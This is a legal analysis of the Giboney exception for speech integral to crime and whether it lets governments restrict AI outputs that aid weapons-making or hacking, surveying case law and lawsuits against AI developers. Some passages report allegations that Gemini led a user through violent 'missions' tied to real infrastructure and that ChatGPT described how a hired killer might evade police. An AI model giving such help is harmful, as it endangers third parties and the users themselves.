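# Giboney v. Empire Storage and the speech-integral-to-crime exception applied to AI

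## The 1949 case and the rule as it stands today

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing most speech, but it does not protect speech that is closely enough tied to a crime. For example, prosecutors can charge someone for a ransom demand or an offer to sell heroin, even though both consist of words. Lawyers call this rule of American constitutional law the exception for "speech integral to criminal conduct", or the Giboney exception, after the U.S. Supreme Court's 1949 decision in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.*

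The rule may have a new use in regulating AI models. A model can answer a user with text or code that would help build a weapon or break into a computer network. If that output is speech, the First Amendment limits laws against producing it, but the exception may allow them. Some lawyers and scholars think the exception covers dangerous outputs. Others think it will seldom apply to the developer, the company that trains the model and offers it to users, because the developer rarely shares the criminal's purpose. Still others deny that outputs are protected speech, in which case the government needs no exception. Much of the argument depends on what the Court held in 1949, which lower courts disagreed about for years.

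### The ice peddlers' picket

In the late 1940s about 200 retail peddlers sold ice door to door in Kansas City, Missouri, from trucks they drove themselves. About 160 of them belonged to a local union of ice and coal drivers. The union wanted the rest to join, in part to improve wages and working conditions, but most refused. So the union asked every wholesale ice distributor in the city to agree not to sell to nonunion peddlers, and all agreed except the Empire Storage and Ice Company.

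Missouri's antitrust statute made such an agreement a felony, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000. Any peddlers Empire turned away could also have sued for triple damages. When Empire refused to agree, the union picketed its premises. The only complaint on the placards, which was true, was that Empire was selling ice to nonunion peddlers.

About 85% of the truck drivers who worked for Empire's customers were union members, and they refused to cross the picket line. A driver who crossed it could be fined or suspended by his own union. Empire's business also fell by 85%. The company sued in state court, which ordered the union to stop picketing around Empire's buildings. The Missouri Supreme Court upheld the order, and the union appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court.

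### Justice Black's reasoning

Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion for a Court that the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Giboney v. Empire Storage and Ice Co. (1949)* describes as unanimous. He addressed antitrust law before speech. Nobody doubted that states may forbid competitors to combine against a buyer or seller, and Black thought the Constitution did not exempt unions from such laws. Legislatures had sometimes chosen to exempt them, but Missouri had not, and good intentions had never been a defense to an antitrust charge. He therefore rejected the union's main argument, that its real aim was better working conditions and any breach of the antitrust statute was incidental to that aim.

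Black then turned to the union's argument that its members were peacefully telling the public true facts about a labor dispute. He replied that the Court could not consider the publicity in isolation. The placards, the patrol, the threat to drivers' union membership and the alliance with other unions' drivers formed "a single and integrated course of conduct" that broke a valid law. Its "sole immediate object" was to make Empire agree to stop selling, and that agreement would have been a felony. The exception takes its name from Black's statement that hardly anyone had ever suggested that the First Amendment protects speech that serves as "an integral part of conduct in violation of a valid criminal statute".

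The union's best precedent was *Thornhill v. Alabama* (1940), in which the Court struck down a state ban on picketing and defended the right to discuss labor disputes. Black distinguished that case because Alabama's law was much broader. It banned nearly all spreading of information near a workplace, including truthful publicity with no illegal aim. Missouri's statute was about restraint of trade, and the injunction stopped a picket meant to bring about one particular felony. Black also pointed out that the *Thornhill* Court had cited with approval an older antitrust case, in which a court order barred lumber dealers from circulating a truthful report to one another as part of a boycott. Speech used to carry out a crime is therefore not protected just because it is accurate.

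The picketers' economic power limits how far the case extends to speech without such power behind it, such as a pamphlet or a web page. Black called the combined economic power of the union and its allies "irresistible" and said they were using it to make Empire follow the union's rules of trade instead of the state's.

The other feature, a procedural one, is that the union did not challenge the injunction as a prior restraint, an order that bars speech in advance. Injunctions against speech are usually prior restraints, and American courts are especially suspicious of them. Black noted that the union had not raised the point, and that it disputed only the state's power to issue an injunction at all, not the order's wording or scope. So although *Giboney* upheld an injunction, it is weak authority on when a court may stop speech before it happens.

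### Where the exception fits

Under modern free-speech law, courts first ask whether a law restricts speech because of what it says. If so, they treat the law as content-based and presume it unconstitutional. To save it, the government must usually prove that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling state interest, a test called strict scrutiny that few laws survive. Justice Neil Gorsuch restated these rules in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) and added that a law that takes one side of a debate is even worse. He also repeated the usual qualification that a content-based restriction does not automatically trigger strict scrutiny in a few categories with a long history, such as fraud, defamation and "fighting words" (insults likely to start a brawl).

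Speech integral to criminal conduct is now on the standard list of categories of speech that the government may restrict because of their content. A ban on publishing nerve-gas recipes plainly depends on content, so a state would find it fairly easy to defend if the recipes fall inside the exception and very hard if they don't.

### Two readings of one opinion

Black gave later courts two passages to quote. In the first, he found that the placards' only purpose was to induce Empire to commit a felony. A few lines later, he wrote that outlawing a course of conduct does not abridge free speech merely because someone "initiated, evidenced, or carried out" the conduct through language. Otherwise, he said, no state could enforce its laws against price-fixing and other conspiracies.

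If the second passage stands on its own, a law aimed at conduct may restrict speech whenever a person engages in that conduct by speaking. Several courts read the case that broadly. In *Commonwealth v. Johnson* (2014), the highest court of Massachusetts applied a criminal harassment statute to online messages, reasoning that "the very act of using the Internet" involves conduct. The federal appeals courts for the Ninth Circuit (2014) and the Third Circuit (2018) reasoned similarly. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit quoted Black's second passage when it upheld a Colorado law on what therapists may say to patients, which later came before the Supreme Court in *Chiles*.

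Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar then at UCLA and now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has made the main argument against this. In 2016 he wrote what he took to be the first in-depth study of the exception, for the *Cornell Law Review*, and published its introduction on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, as *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*. He returned to the subject in June 2025 with a friend-of-the-court brief in the Colorado case, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Eugene Volokh in Support of Neither Party*.

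His central objection is that the broad reading is circular. Suppose a state makes it a crime to send emails that annoy people, and a defendant argues that the First Amendment protects annoying emails. On the broad reading, the state can answer that his emails were integral to the crime of sending annoying emails. The state could defend any ban on speech the same way. A federal trial court in Delaware saw the same problem in *United States v. Matusiewicz* (2015). In a passage quoted in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the court said that if the government could criminalize a type of speech this way, the speech "would automatically be integral to committing the offense". Volokh also responds to the Massachusetts court's point about the internet, arguing that by the same reasoning a newspaper article would be conduct, since a printing press has to put ink on paper.

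He therefore reads *Giboney* to require that the speech help cause, or threaten, a crime separate from the speech itself. In *Giboney*, that crime was Empire's agreement to join the boycott. If no such crime had been in prospect, the exception would not have justified banning the picketing.

Many state courts agreed, often in cases about harassment or stalking laws that criminalized upsetting someone with words. Volokh cites rulings from the top courts of New York (2014), Illinois (2017), New Jersey (2017), Minnesota (2019) and Michigan (2024), and from the highest criminal court of Texas (2019). The Michigan justices required an illegal scheme "independent of the speech that might be used to facilitate" it. The Minnesota court struck down a stalking-by-mail law because prosecutors could use it against speech not meant to bring about any further crime.

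The history also favors the narrow reading. By 1949 the Court had set aside punishments under laws against breach of the peace and contempt of court, both of which cover plenty of physical conduct, because the state was punishing the defendants for what they had communicated. Black cited one of those cases, *Bridges v. California* (1941), in *Giboney* as a reminder of how much free speech matters, so he can hardly have meant to undo it a few lines later.

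Volokh thinks a separate crime is necessary but not sufficient for restricting speech under the rule. Speech that tends to cause a crime "opens the door to possible restrictions", he wrote in 2016, but courts must draw those restrictions tightly enough to protect speech that informs or persuades people who will never break the law. He would treat the 1949 rule more as "a guide to generating other exceptions" than as an exception in its own right. His model is incitement. Speech that urges lawbreaking can lead to crime, but the Court lets states punish it only when the speaker intends imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

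This matters most for crime-facilitating speech, which gives information useful for a crime whether or not the speaker wants the crime to happen. By 2016 lower courts had stretched the exception to cover some such speech. The best-known case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), about a manual for hired killers. According to Volokh, the Supreme Court itself had applied the exception to child pornography, the solicitation of crimes and the announcement of discriminatory policies.

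### The revival

By Volokh's count, the Supreme Court did not cite *Giboney* from 1991 to 2005, then cited it six times between 2006 and the publication of his article. He traces the change to Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Antonin Scalia, who wanted exceptions to free speech to come from history and tradition rather than from judges weighing the value of speech against its harm. They also wanted to keep a few exceptions, including the one for child pornography, that they could not easily trace back very far. *Giboney* gave them a convenient basis for these because it was an old case that treated some speech as part of a crime. Black had once been in a similar position. He was famous for rejecting exceptions for obscenity and libel, yet he could accept that states may punish threats and solicitation by calling that speech part of illegal conduct. Volokh concedes that a cynic would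 say this label only hides the fact that judges are still weighing the speech's value against its harm.

In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the revived rule to a federal law that made it a crime to offer or request child pornography, even where no such material existed. A person who solicited it from an undercover agent with nothing to sell was still guilty. The Court upheld the law 7–2 (First Amendment Encyclopedia, "United States v. Williams"). Citing *Giboney*, Scalia wrote for the majority that offers to engage in illegal transactions are "categorically excluded from First Amendment protection". The appeals court had thought this applied only to commercial offers. Scalia disagreed because it would be odd if a state could ban offers to sell illegal drugs but had to permit offers to give them away.

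Scalia drew two distinctions that bear on later disputes. The first is between proposing a crime and advocating crime in the abstract. Someone who says "I encourage you to obtain child pornography" falls outside the statute, while someone who recommends a particular item in order to start a transfer falls within it. The second concerns the speaker's state of mind. The statute requires knowledge, and Scalia compared it with laws against conspiracy, incitement and solicitation, which all punish speech "intended to induce or commence illegal activities". The speaker must intend to bring about a crime, even if the crime never happens.

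The same exception appeared in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a federal ban on the commercial sale of certain depictions of animal cruelty violated the First Amendment. Roberts wrote the opinion (SCOTUSblog, *United States v. Stevens*). Congress had passed the law in 1999 to stop "crush videos", a fetish genre in which women trample small animals, but prosecutors never used it for that purpose, as the lawyer Robert Corn-Revere (2010) pointed out on the day of the ruling.

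The government wanted depictions of animal cruelty treated as a new category of unprotected speech, so Roberts had to explain why they differed from child pornography. He relied on *Giboney*, writing that the market for child pornography was "intrinsically related" to the abuse of the children in the images, because buyers gave producers a reason to commit more of it. The abuse was the separate crime, so the exception can cover speech that increases demand for a crime as well as requests for a crime, though the Court has never said that all speech with such an effect loses protection. The Court cited *Giboney* again in 2023 in *United States v. Hansen*, a case about speech that encourages illegal immigration, and there too it emphasized speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act.

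### *Chiles v. Salazar*

Unlike these rulings, the Colorado case told lower courts to drop the broad reading. In 2019 the state had forbidden licensed counselors to practice "conversion therapy" on minors, which it defined as any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who only talks with her clients, asked the federal courts to stop Colorado from applying the law to those conversations. The Tenth Circuit refused, reasoning that counseling was conduct and that the law affected speech only because counseling "necessarily involves speech".

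On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed 8–1. Colorado had argued that its law mostly regulated treatment and only occasionally restricted speech. Gorsuch answered that this was the wrong question. A law escapes strict scrutiny as a regulation of speech incident to conduct if it restricts speech "only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct", or if it restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a city enforces its ban on outdoor fires against a protester who burns a flag.

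For the first situation, he cited *Williams*, page 502 of *Giboney* and pages 3 to 11 of Volokh's brief. Page 502 contains the passage the Tenth Circuit had favored. In the cited pages of the brief, Volokh argues that the exception requires a separate crime.

Colorado's law failed the test because Chiles's speech had no "close causal connection to some separately unlawful conduct like a traditional crime". Her clients wanted to change their feelings or behavior, and Colorado agreed that they were free to try. It also conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give them the same advice. Her speech was therefore not integral to any crime, and the state was regulating the speech itself, based on its viewpoint.

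The separate-crime requirement is now part of the Supreme Court's own reasoning, and a state can no longer defend a speech ban as a conduct law just by defining the speech as the prohibited conduct. The Court held only that the lower courts had reviewed Colorado's law too leniently as applied to talk therapy, and it sent the case back. It did not strike down the whole law, and nobody had asked it to protect physical treatments such as electric shocks.

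The Court also had no reason to say how close a "close causal connection" must be, because Chiles's case involved no crime. The opinion's wording varies on this point. Gorsuch wrote that states may ban speech promoting the sale of contraband because it is "often bound up with" traditional crime, which sounds looser than a close causal link. He also did not mention the speaker's purpose, although purpose was central to both *Giboney* and *Williams*. If causation alone were enough, someone who wrote a chemistry textbook might be held responsible when a reader poisons someone, and no justice has suggested that. The mental-state rules in the older cases probably survive, and the Court did not need them to decide *Chiles*. The phrase "like a traditional crime" is also unclear. Volokh would count torts as well as crimes, but the Court did not say whether it agrees or whether a newly created regulatory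 offense would qualify.

Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority but wrote separately, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, about laws that regulate speech based on its content but take no side in a debate. Such a law, she wrote, "would raise a different and more difficult question", because the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny where there is no real risk that officials are suppressing ideas. A ban on detailed weapons instructions could well be such a law.

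Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, thought the majority had confused "integral" with "incidentally." Speech is integral to conduct when the two are bound together. A law burdens speech incidentally when the state is pursuing some other goal, such as safe medical care, and she thought the state's goal was what mattered. This is a more careful defense of Colorado's position than the Tenth Circuit's, because it depends on what the state is trying to do and not merely on what the state calls the speech. But it would let a state restrict speech for its content whenever regulators had a good enough aim, and eight justices would not accept that. Her other complaint, that the majority had offered "no cohesive narrative" to explain why the exception exists or how it works, is harder to answer.

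Companies and states are already fighting over the new wording, in a setting close to that of *Giboney*. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) describes a suit by RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, against a New York law that restricts such tools. RealPage cites *Chiles* to argue that its recommendations are advice and therefore speech. New York replies, using Gorsuch's test, that conversion therapy is generally lawful but a conspiracy to restrain trade is not, so the software's recommendations are integral to unlawful conduct. The judge had not ruled on RealPage's request for an injunction by mid-July 2026. The state's argument looks sound to the extent that it can point to price-fixing among landlords, which would be illegal whatever software they used. If the only illegal act is running software that the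 new law forbids, the argument is circular in the way Volokh describes.

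## The argument that detailed criminal instructions from a model are unprotected

Building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network is already a crime whether or not a chatbot helps, so a law against dangerous model outputs need not be circular. Three sections of the federal criminal code are most relevant. Section 175 sets a penalty of up to life in prison for developing, producing or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. Section 229 bans chemical weapons and prohibits helping someone else make or acquire one. Section 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers unauthorized access to computers and sending code that deliberately damages them. If a model's answer helps a user commit one of these crimes, the government can point to that crime as the "separately unlawful conduct" that the Court asked for in *Chiles*.

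But a person can explain how to commit a crime without asking anyone to commit it, and the Supreme Court has never decided when the First Amendment protects such explanations. Those who think the exception covers model outputs have to rely on lower-court cases about manuals, seminars and private lessons.

### The *Hit Man* case

On the night of March 3, 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Mildred's ex-husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired him. Trevor was quadriplegic, and Lawrence, his father, would receive about $2 million from a legal settlement over Trevor's injuries if Trevor and Mildred died. Police found *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* in Perry's apartment. Paladin Press, a Colorado publisher, sold the 130-page guide to contract killing by mail order. Perry had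 followed its advice on finding a client, choosing a weapon, carrying out the killings and hiding the evidence.

The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. The parties agreed on a set of facts so that the court could decide only the First Amendment question. Paladin stipulated that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, that it "intended and had knowledge" that they would use it to plan murders for hire, and that it had assisted Perry in these murders. The trial judge still ruled for Paladin, reasoning that *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the source of the modern incitement test, protected the book because it taught murder but did not incite it.

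In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel reversed. Judge J. Michael Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of lawbreaking, not technical instruction in it. He quoted both of Black's passages from *Giboney* and cited decisions rejecting First Amendment defenses from people who sold drug-making instructions or taught tax evasion. The manual was so detailed, he wrote, that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" with the killer. The holding is narrower than this language. It covers a defendant who has the specific purpose of assisting a crime and whose help goes beyond abstract advocacy.

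Luttig thought a jury could infer that purpose even without the stipulations. The book called itself "an instruction book on murder" and encouraged readers to commit it, Paladin's catalogue pitched it to would-be criminals, and it had no plausible lawful use. He also named speech that the ruling would not affect, including news reports, films that a criminal happens to copy, and manuals on activities that are usually lawful. He suggested that the First Amendment may bar holding publishers with a large general audience liable solely for knowing that someone could misuse the information.

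The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP 1998). Paladin settled in May 1999, days before the trial, agreeing to withdraw the book, pay the families several million dollars and donate to two charities of their choice. It had sold at least 13,000 copies of *Hit Man* by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of 'Hit Man' Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying*. Publishers Weekly's *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999) put the rumored sum at around $5 million and reported Paladin's complaint that its insurer had made the decision to settle. No jury decided whether Paladin was liable, and the appeals court's ruling binds only the federal courts of five states.

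### Advice to a crowd and advice to one taxpayer

Luttig relied in part on the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Freeman* (1985), in which the outcome depended on who was listening. John Freeman, a tax protester, held seminars at which he showed people how to fill in their returns to make their wages appear nontaxable. A jury convicted him on 14 counts of aiding and counseling the filing of false returns. Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, reversed 12 of the convictions and affirmed two.

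Twelve of the counts concerned the seminars. Some evidence suggested that Freeman had been attacking the tax laws in general, and he had told some audiences to check his advice because he was not a lawyer. The trial judge should therefore have let the jury consider a free-speech defense, under which the advice was protected unless Freeman intended to produce an imminent crime and was likely to succeed. The other two counts concerned Lonnie Prather, who brought Freeman his returns and asked whether he had followed the instructions correctly. Freeman drafted one return for him and approved the forms he had filled in. Kennedy saw no free-speech issue in those two counts, because the words were so close to the false filing "as to become part of the ultimate crime itself".

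*Freeman* supports the case against chatbots less fully than Luttig's use of it suggests. The seminars also gave technical instruction, yet Kennedy applied the incitement test to them, which Luttig would not have done. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Freeman* (1986), an order on rehearing, added that trial and appeals judges must examine the whole record themselves and not leave the constitutional question to the jury. The Prather counts do support the case against chatbots, since a user who shows a chatbot his work and asks what he got wrong does much what Prather did.

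### A federal crime of teaching

Congress has also made some teaching a crime in its own right. Since 1999, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) has banned teaching anyone how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. Weapons of mass destruction include biological and chemical weapons. The ban applies only if the defendant meets either an intent clause or a knowledge clause. The intent clause requires acting "with the intent that the teaching, demonstration, or information be used for" a federal crime of violence, or to further one. The knowledge clause covers instructing a particular person "knowing that such person intends to use the teaching, demonstration, or information for" such a crime. The subsection does not mention hacking, so a prosecutor in a computer case would have to rely on the general law of aiding and abetting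 or on 18 U.S.C. § 1030.

The sponsors' broader first draft would have covered people who knew that criminals would "likely" use the information. The Justice Department advised Congress in 1997 that it would be constitutionally safer to require knowledge of another person's present intent than knowledge of some future event. This distinction matters for AI because a developer can be nearly certain that a few of its many users will ask for help with crimes without knowing who those users are.

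Prosecutors have seldom used the subsection. Miller, a federal judge in San Diego, considered the intent clause in *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2006), in the case of Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist with an arson conviction. At a public lecture in 2003, Coronado had answered an audience question by describing how he made the device he used in that arson. He argued that the law was overbroad, meaning it punished too much protected speech. Miller disagreed, citing *Giboney*, because the clause applies only to someone who specifically intends a violent crime. He did not decide whether applying the clause to this lecture was constitutional.

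An appeals court first considered the knowledge clause in 2025, when the Fourth Circuit decided *United States v. Arthur*. Christopher Arthur sold manuals and training on "wartime tactics". An FBI informant told him that federal firearms agents had been to the informant's house and would probably return, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to fortify the house with explosives. A jury convicted Arthur, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, 20 of them for the lesson and the rest for illegal weapons.

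Arthur argued only that the clause was overbroad, not that the First Amendment protected his own lesson. The court rejected the challenge 2–1, holding that the speech the clause covers is largely integral to criminal conduct. Judge G. Steven Agee compared the lesson to delivering explosives to a customer who the supplier knows is planning a murder. He considered that delivery plainly part of the crime and saw no difference when the supplier provides knowledge instead. It did not matter to him that the clause requires only knowledge of the learner's plan, whereas aiding and abetting ordinarily requires that the helper intend the crime.

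This decision is the best authority so far for treating dangerous instructions as unprotected. It came four months before *Chiles* and quotes the passage of *Giboney* that courts had read too broadly. The outcome should still stand, because the violent crime the learner has in mind is separate from the teaching. Agee's account of causation is weaker. He assumed that the learner would lack the means to commit the crime without the lesson, but the statute does not require that. The Justice Department had told Congress in 1997 that anyone with internet access could find bomb-making information. If courts read the "close causal connection" in *Chiles* strictly, a defendant could argue that the user would have found the same facts elsewhere.

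Judge Roger Gregory dissented because he thought the exception covers speech that is itself the means of committing a crime, as in extortion or perjury, and not speech that makes someone else's crime easier. He also worried that prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing that a defendant ignored warning signs. A physics professor who receives a threatening letter from a student might then cancel a lecture on combustion. Agee answered that the speaker must know of a specific person's plan when teaching. Someone who mails a bomb-making book to ten people and only later hears that one of them plans an attack has not violated this clause.

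### From publishing to coaching

Agee suggested in a footnote that the knowledge clause covers teaching directed at specified people but not information "just sent out into the ether". A chatbot's answer goes to one person, often after that person has explained what it is for. The answer can be tailored to the user's skills and equipment, and the user can ask for more help when something fails. *Hit Man* could do none of this, and McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, calls the book "an inert object" that could not adapt itself to its readers.

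Tone (2026), a critic of lawsuits against AI companies, accepts that this difference can matter. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, he argues that most chatbot answers deserve the protection they would have in a book or from a stranger. But he distinguishes a stranger who explains in general terms how someone might commit a crime from one who offers "informed collaboration". If you tell the stranger which bank you plan to rob, and he coaches you through it and suggests where to hide the money, he may lose First Amendment protection under the *Giboney* exception. Tone draws a similar line for publishers, between generic bomb-making instructions and a guide that tells a named terrorist group how to blow up a particular building. He doubts that developers will often know enough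 about their users to count as informed collaborators.

The coaching argument therefore works for certain conversations, but a state that wants to ban all detailed answers on a subject, whatever the user has said, needs a different one. In April 2026 McHugh asked ChatGPT how a hired killer might avoid the police, and it listed the traces investigators look for. It refused when she asked again in July. She was a journalist researching an article, and the April answer was no more a collaboration in murder than a detective novel is. If she had named a victim and a date, the same list would look much more like Freeman's help to Prather.

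### When Volokh would allow restrictions

In his 2005 article *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh starts from the fact that information useful to criminals is usually useful to other people too. They may need it to do lawful work, judge a public policy or protect themselves, or they may just be curious. He would protect most such speech even when the speaker knows that some readers will misuse it. He is also wary of tests that depend on the speaker's purpose, because purpose is hard to prove and juries may guess at it. But he would allow restrictions when speakers address particular people they know to be criminals, when the information has almost no lawful use, or when it could lead to extraordinarily severe harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague.

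A user who tells a chatbot that he wants to poison a crowd, and then asks how, is a known criminal listener if anyone can be said to know what he typed. He would not be one if he asked the same question without explanation. Security code raises this issue more often, because attackers and defenders want the same programs. A company can test its network for a flaw with the same program that a thief would use to break in. Only the request, or what the user said before it, is likely to show which of them is asking.

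The two kinds of output differ more sharply in whether they have lawful uses. General facts about pathogens or toxins are useful to doctors, emergency planners and novelists, but a complete plan for producing and releasing a weapon is useful to very few people who don't intend to carry it out. Some computer information, such as a stolen password, is similarly limited, but most exploit code isn't. Volokh cites a 2003 case in which federal prosecutors asked an appeals court to overturn the section 1030 conviction they had won against a man who had publicized a security flaw. They conceded that they had not shown he meant to help attackers rather than to get the software's maker to fix the flaw.

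Courts have sometimes treated software as part of a crime. In *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), which Luttig cited in *Rice*, the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a program for recording and analyzing illegal sports bets, calling it "too instrumental in and intertwined with" the crime. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Defense Distributed, which publishes code for 3D-printing guns and had sued New Jersey over an order to stop supplying the code there. McHugh quotes Judge Cheryl Ann Krause's remark that blanket protection for code as speech is "no more viable in cyberspace than it is in physical space". Krause held only that the company had failed to show that its code was protected, not that gun code never is.

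The extraordinary-harm condition helps a state most because it can be met without knowing anything about the user. It would cover detailed help with a biological weapon that could start an epidemic, even though some of the same information has scientific value, but not help with ordinary explosives. It would seldom cover help with hacking, though an attack on a power grid might come close. One precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal trial judge barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The appeals court dismissed the appeal, so no higher court reviewed the order.

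Courts don't have to follow Volokh's conditions. A restriction based only on extraordinary harm would stretch the *Giboney* exception, since it could apply where nobody has planned a crime. Such a restriction fits better with his later suggestion that the 1949 *Giboney* rule is a guide to making other exceptions.

### The lawsuits so far

Few plaintiffs have tried to prove that an AI company aided a crime. Tone cites a tracker that listed nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers by August 2026, and finds that such suits often rely most heavily on products liability, which treats the model as a defective product. Plaintiffs have good reason to prefer that theory because they don't have to prove fault, let alone a criminal purpose.

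An exception is a suit alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT aided and abetted a mass shooting at a university. OpenAI has argued that the chatbot's output is protected speech. According to *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026), the case was still at an early stage in July 2026, and courts had given no definitive guidance on that defense.

The allegations that come closest to coaching are in a suit against Google. A father says that the company's Gemini model led his son through violent "missions" that ended in the son's suicide. According to the complaint, which Tone quotes, the instructions were "tied to real companies, real coordinates, and real infrastructure". If that is accurate, the instructions were far more specific than anything in *Hit Man*. But the model allegedly proposed the violence, whereas the informant came to Arthur with his own plan.

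A better-known case against the chatbot company Character.AI, over the suicide of a 14-year-old, leaves the question open. McHugh reports that the judge rejected the company's free-speech defense and that the company agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits. The claims concerned a vulnerable user's mental health, not instructions for a crime against someone else.

McHugh also describes warnings inside OpenAI about a teenager who shot and killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. In the preceding months, about a dozen employees had urged their supervisors to report her to the police because of what she had typed into ChatGPT about gun violence, but the company's leaders decided that her messages did not meet their criteria. Such warnings bear on what a company can know. Under the reasoning in *Arthur*, they could matter to any help the model gave a user afterwards, but not to answers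 it had already given. The employees, however, objected to the company's failure to alert the police, which is different from helping with the attack.

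## The argument that the exception will seldom reach the developer

Even if the exception covers a model's answer, a prosecutor still has to charge someone and usually has to prove what that person knew or wanted. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023), probably the fullest application of *Giboney* to model outputs, concludes that developers will rarely be liable.

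Their test case is a user who asks a model for a manual on becoming a hitman, follows it closely and kills someone. The murder is a separate crime, and under *Rice* a human author of the same manual might have to pay damages. But a model doesn't intend anything, so a court would have to look for a mental state in the people who built and run it. The authors expect courts to treat releasing a system that answers users' questions as the company's own act. Even so, nobody at the company decided to write this manual for this killer, whereas Paladin, the publisher in *Rice*, had admitted that it meant to help criminals.

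Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, faces this problem in a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's exchanges with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* quotes Uthmeier as saying the chatbot would face a murder charge "if that bot were a person". Since it isn't, he needs evidence about the company. His prosecutors have subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI denies responsibility. WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that by September 2026 he wanted new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes. That may mean he doubts that existing law reaches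 them.

Henderson and colleagues think that negligence is not enough for liability and that general knowledge that a model gives dangerous advice probably isn't either. They think a developer would most likely become liable through the way it trains the model. Companies pay people to rate or write answers so that the model learns to give better ones. Suppose a company tells these workers to make the model helpful with every request and makes no exception for criminal ones. A worker who then improves its answers to people planning crimes does so knowingly and on the company's instructions. Henderson and colleagues expect such lapses to be rare. They find it more plausible that courts would hold outsiders liable for retraining a model specifically to cause harm, if someone can prove that purpose.

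All of this assumes that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most liability for what other people post, doesn't block the claim first. According to the paper, that protection is weaker when the model composes new text than when it quotes someone else's.

The weak point in the training example is that the worker knows what kind of crime the model will assist but not who will commit it. The Supreme Court has become stricter about the link to a particular offender.

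### Passive and active help

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting terrorism. They said the companies knew the group used their platforms, failed to remove it and let their algorithms recommend its posts. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies because the group had used features open to everyone and the plaintiffs could not connect the algorithms closely enough to the attack. Failing to keep wrongdoers off a service does not ordinarily count as aiding them, unless some other rule creates a duty to act.

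The Court left room for a different result if a platform "consciously and selectively chose to promote" a particular terrorist group's content. Because that help would be so direct, the platform might be liable on weaker proof of what it knew.

A chatbot partly resembles both situations. The developer offers the same service to everyone, as Twitter did, but the model also writes an answer for one user's problem, which is more active than leaving a stranger's post online. A plaintiff could therefore argue, by inference from *Taamneh*, that a court should require less knowledge when the instructions are tailored. The developer would reply that the Court was describing a choice by a company's staff to favor a particular group, and that its own staff made no such choice.

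Two later rulings help the developer. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that seven American gun manufacturers had aided dealers' illegal sales to traffickers. Justice Kagan wrote, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that breaks the law. In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson noted that Mexico had not identified the dealers who committed the underlying crimes, as Amy Howe reported for SCOTUSblog. The ruling mostly confirms *Taamneh* and extends it to companies that sell dangerous goods. A developer that knows only that some unidentified users will misuse its model is in much the same position as the gun makers.

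*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) makes liability even harder to prove, but only in copyright law. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers shared songs illegally. Over about two years, Cox received more than 163,000 notices listing the internet addresses of suspected infringers, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). The Court held that a provider is liable for its users' copying only if it intended its service to be used for that, so knowledge alone is not enough, as Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

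Henderson and colleagues had drawn on older copyright rulings that distinguished knowing about specific infringements from knowing generally that users infringe. After *Cox*, even specific knowledge doesn't make a provider liable for contributing to a user's infringement. The law firm Knobbe Martens lists generative AI services among the businesses the ruling may affect.

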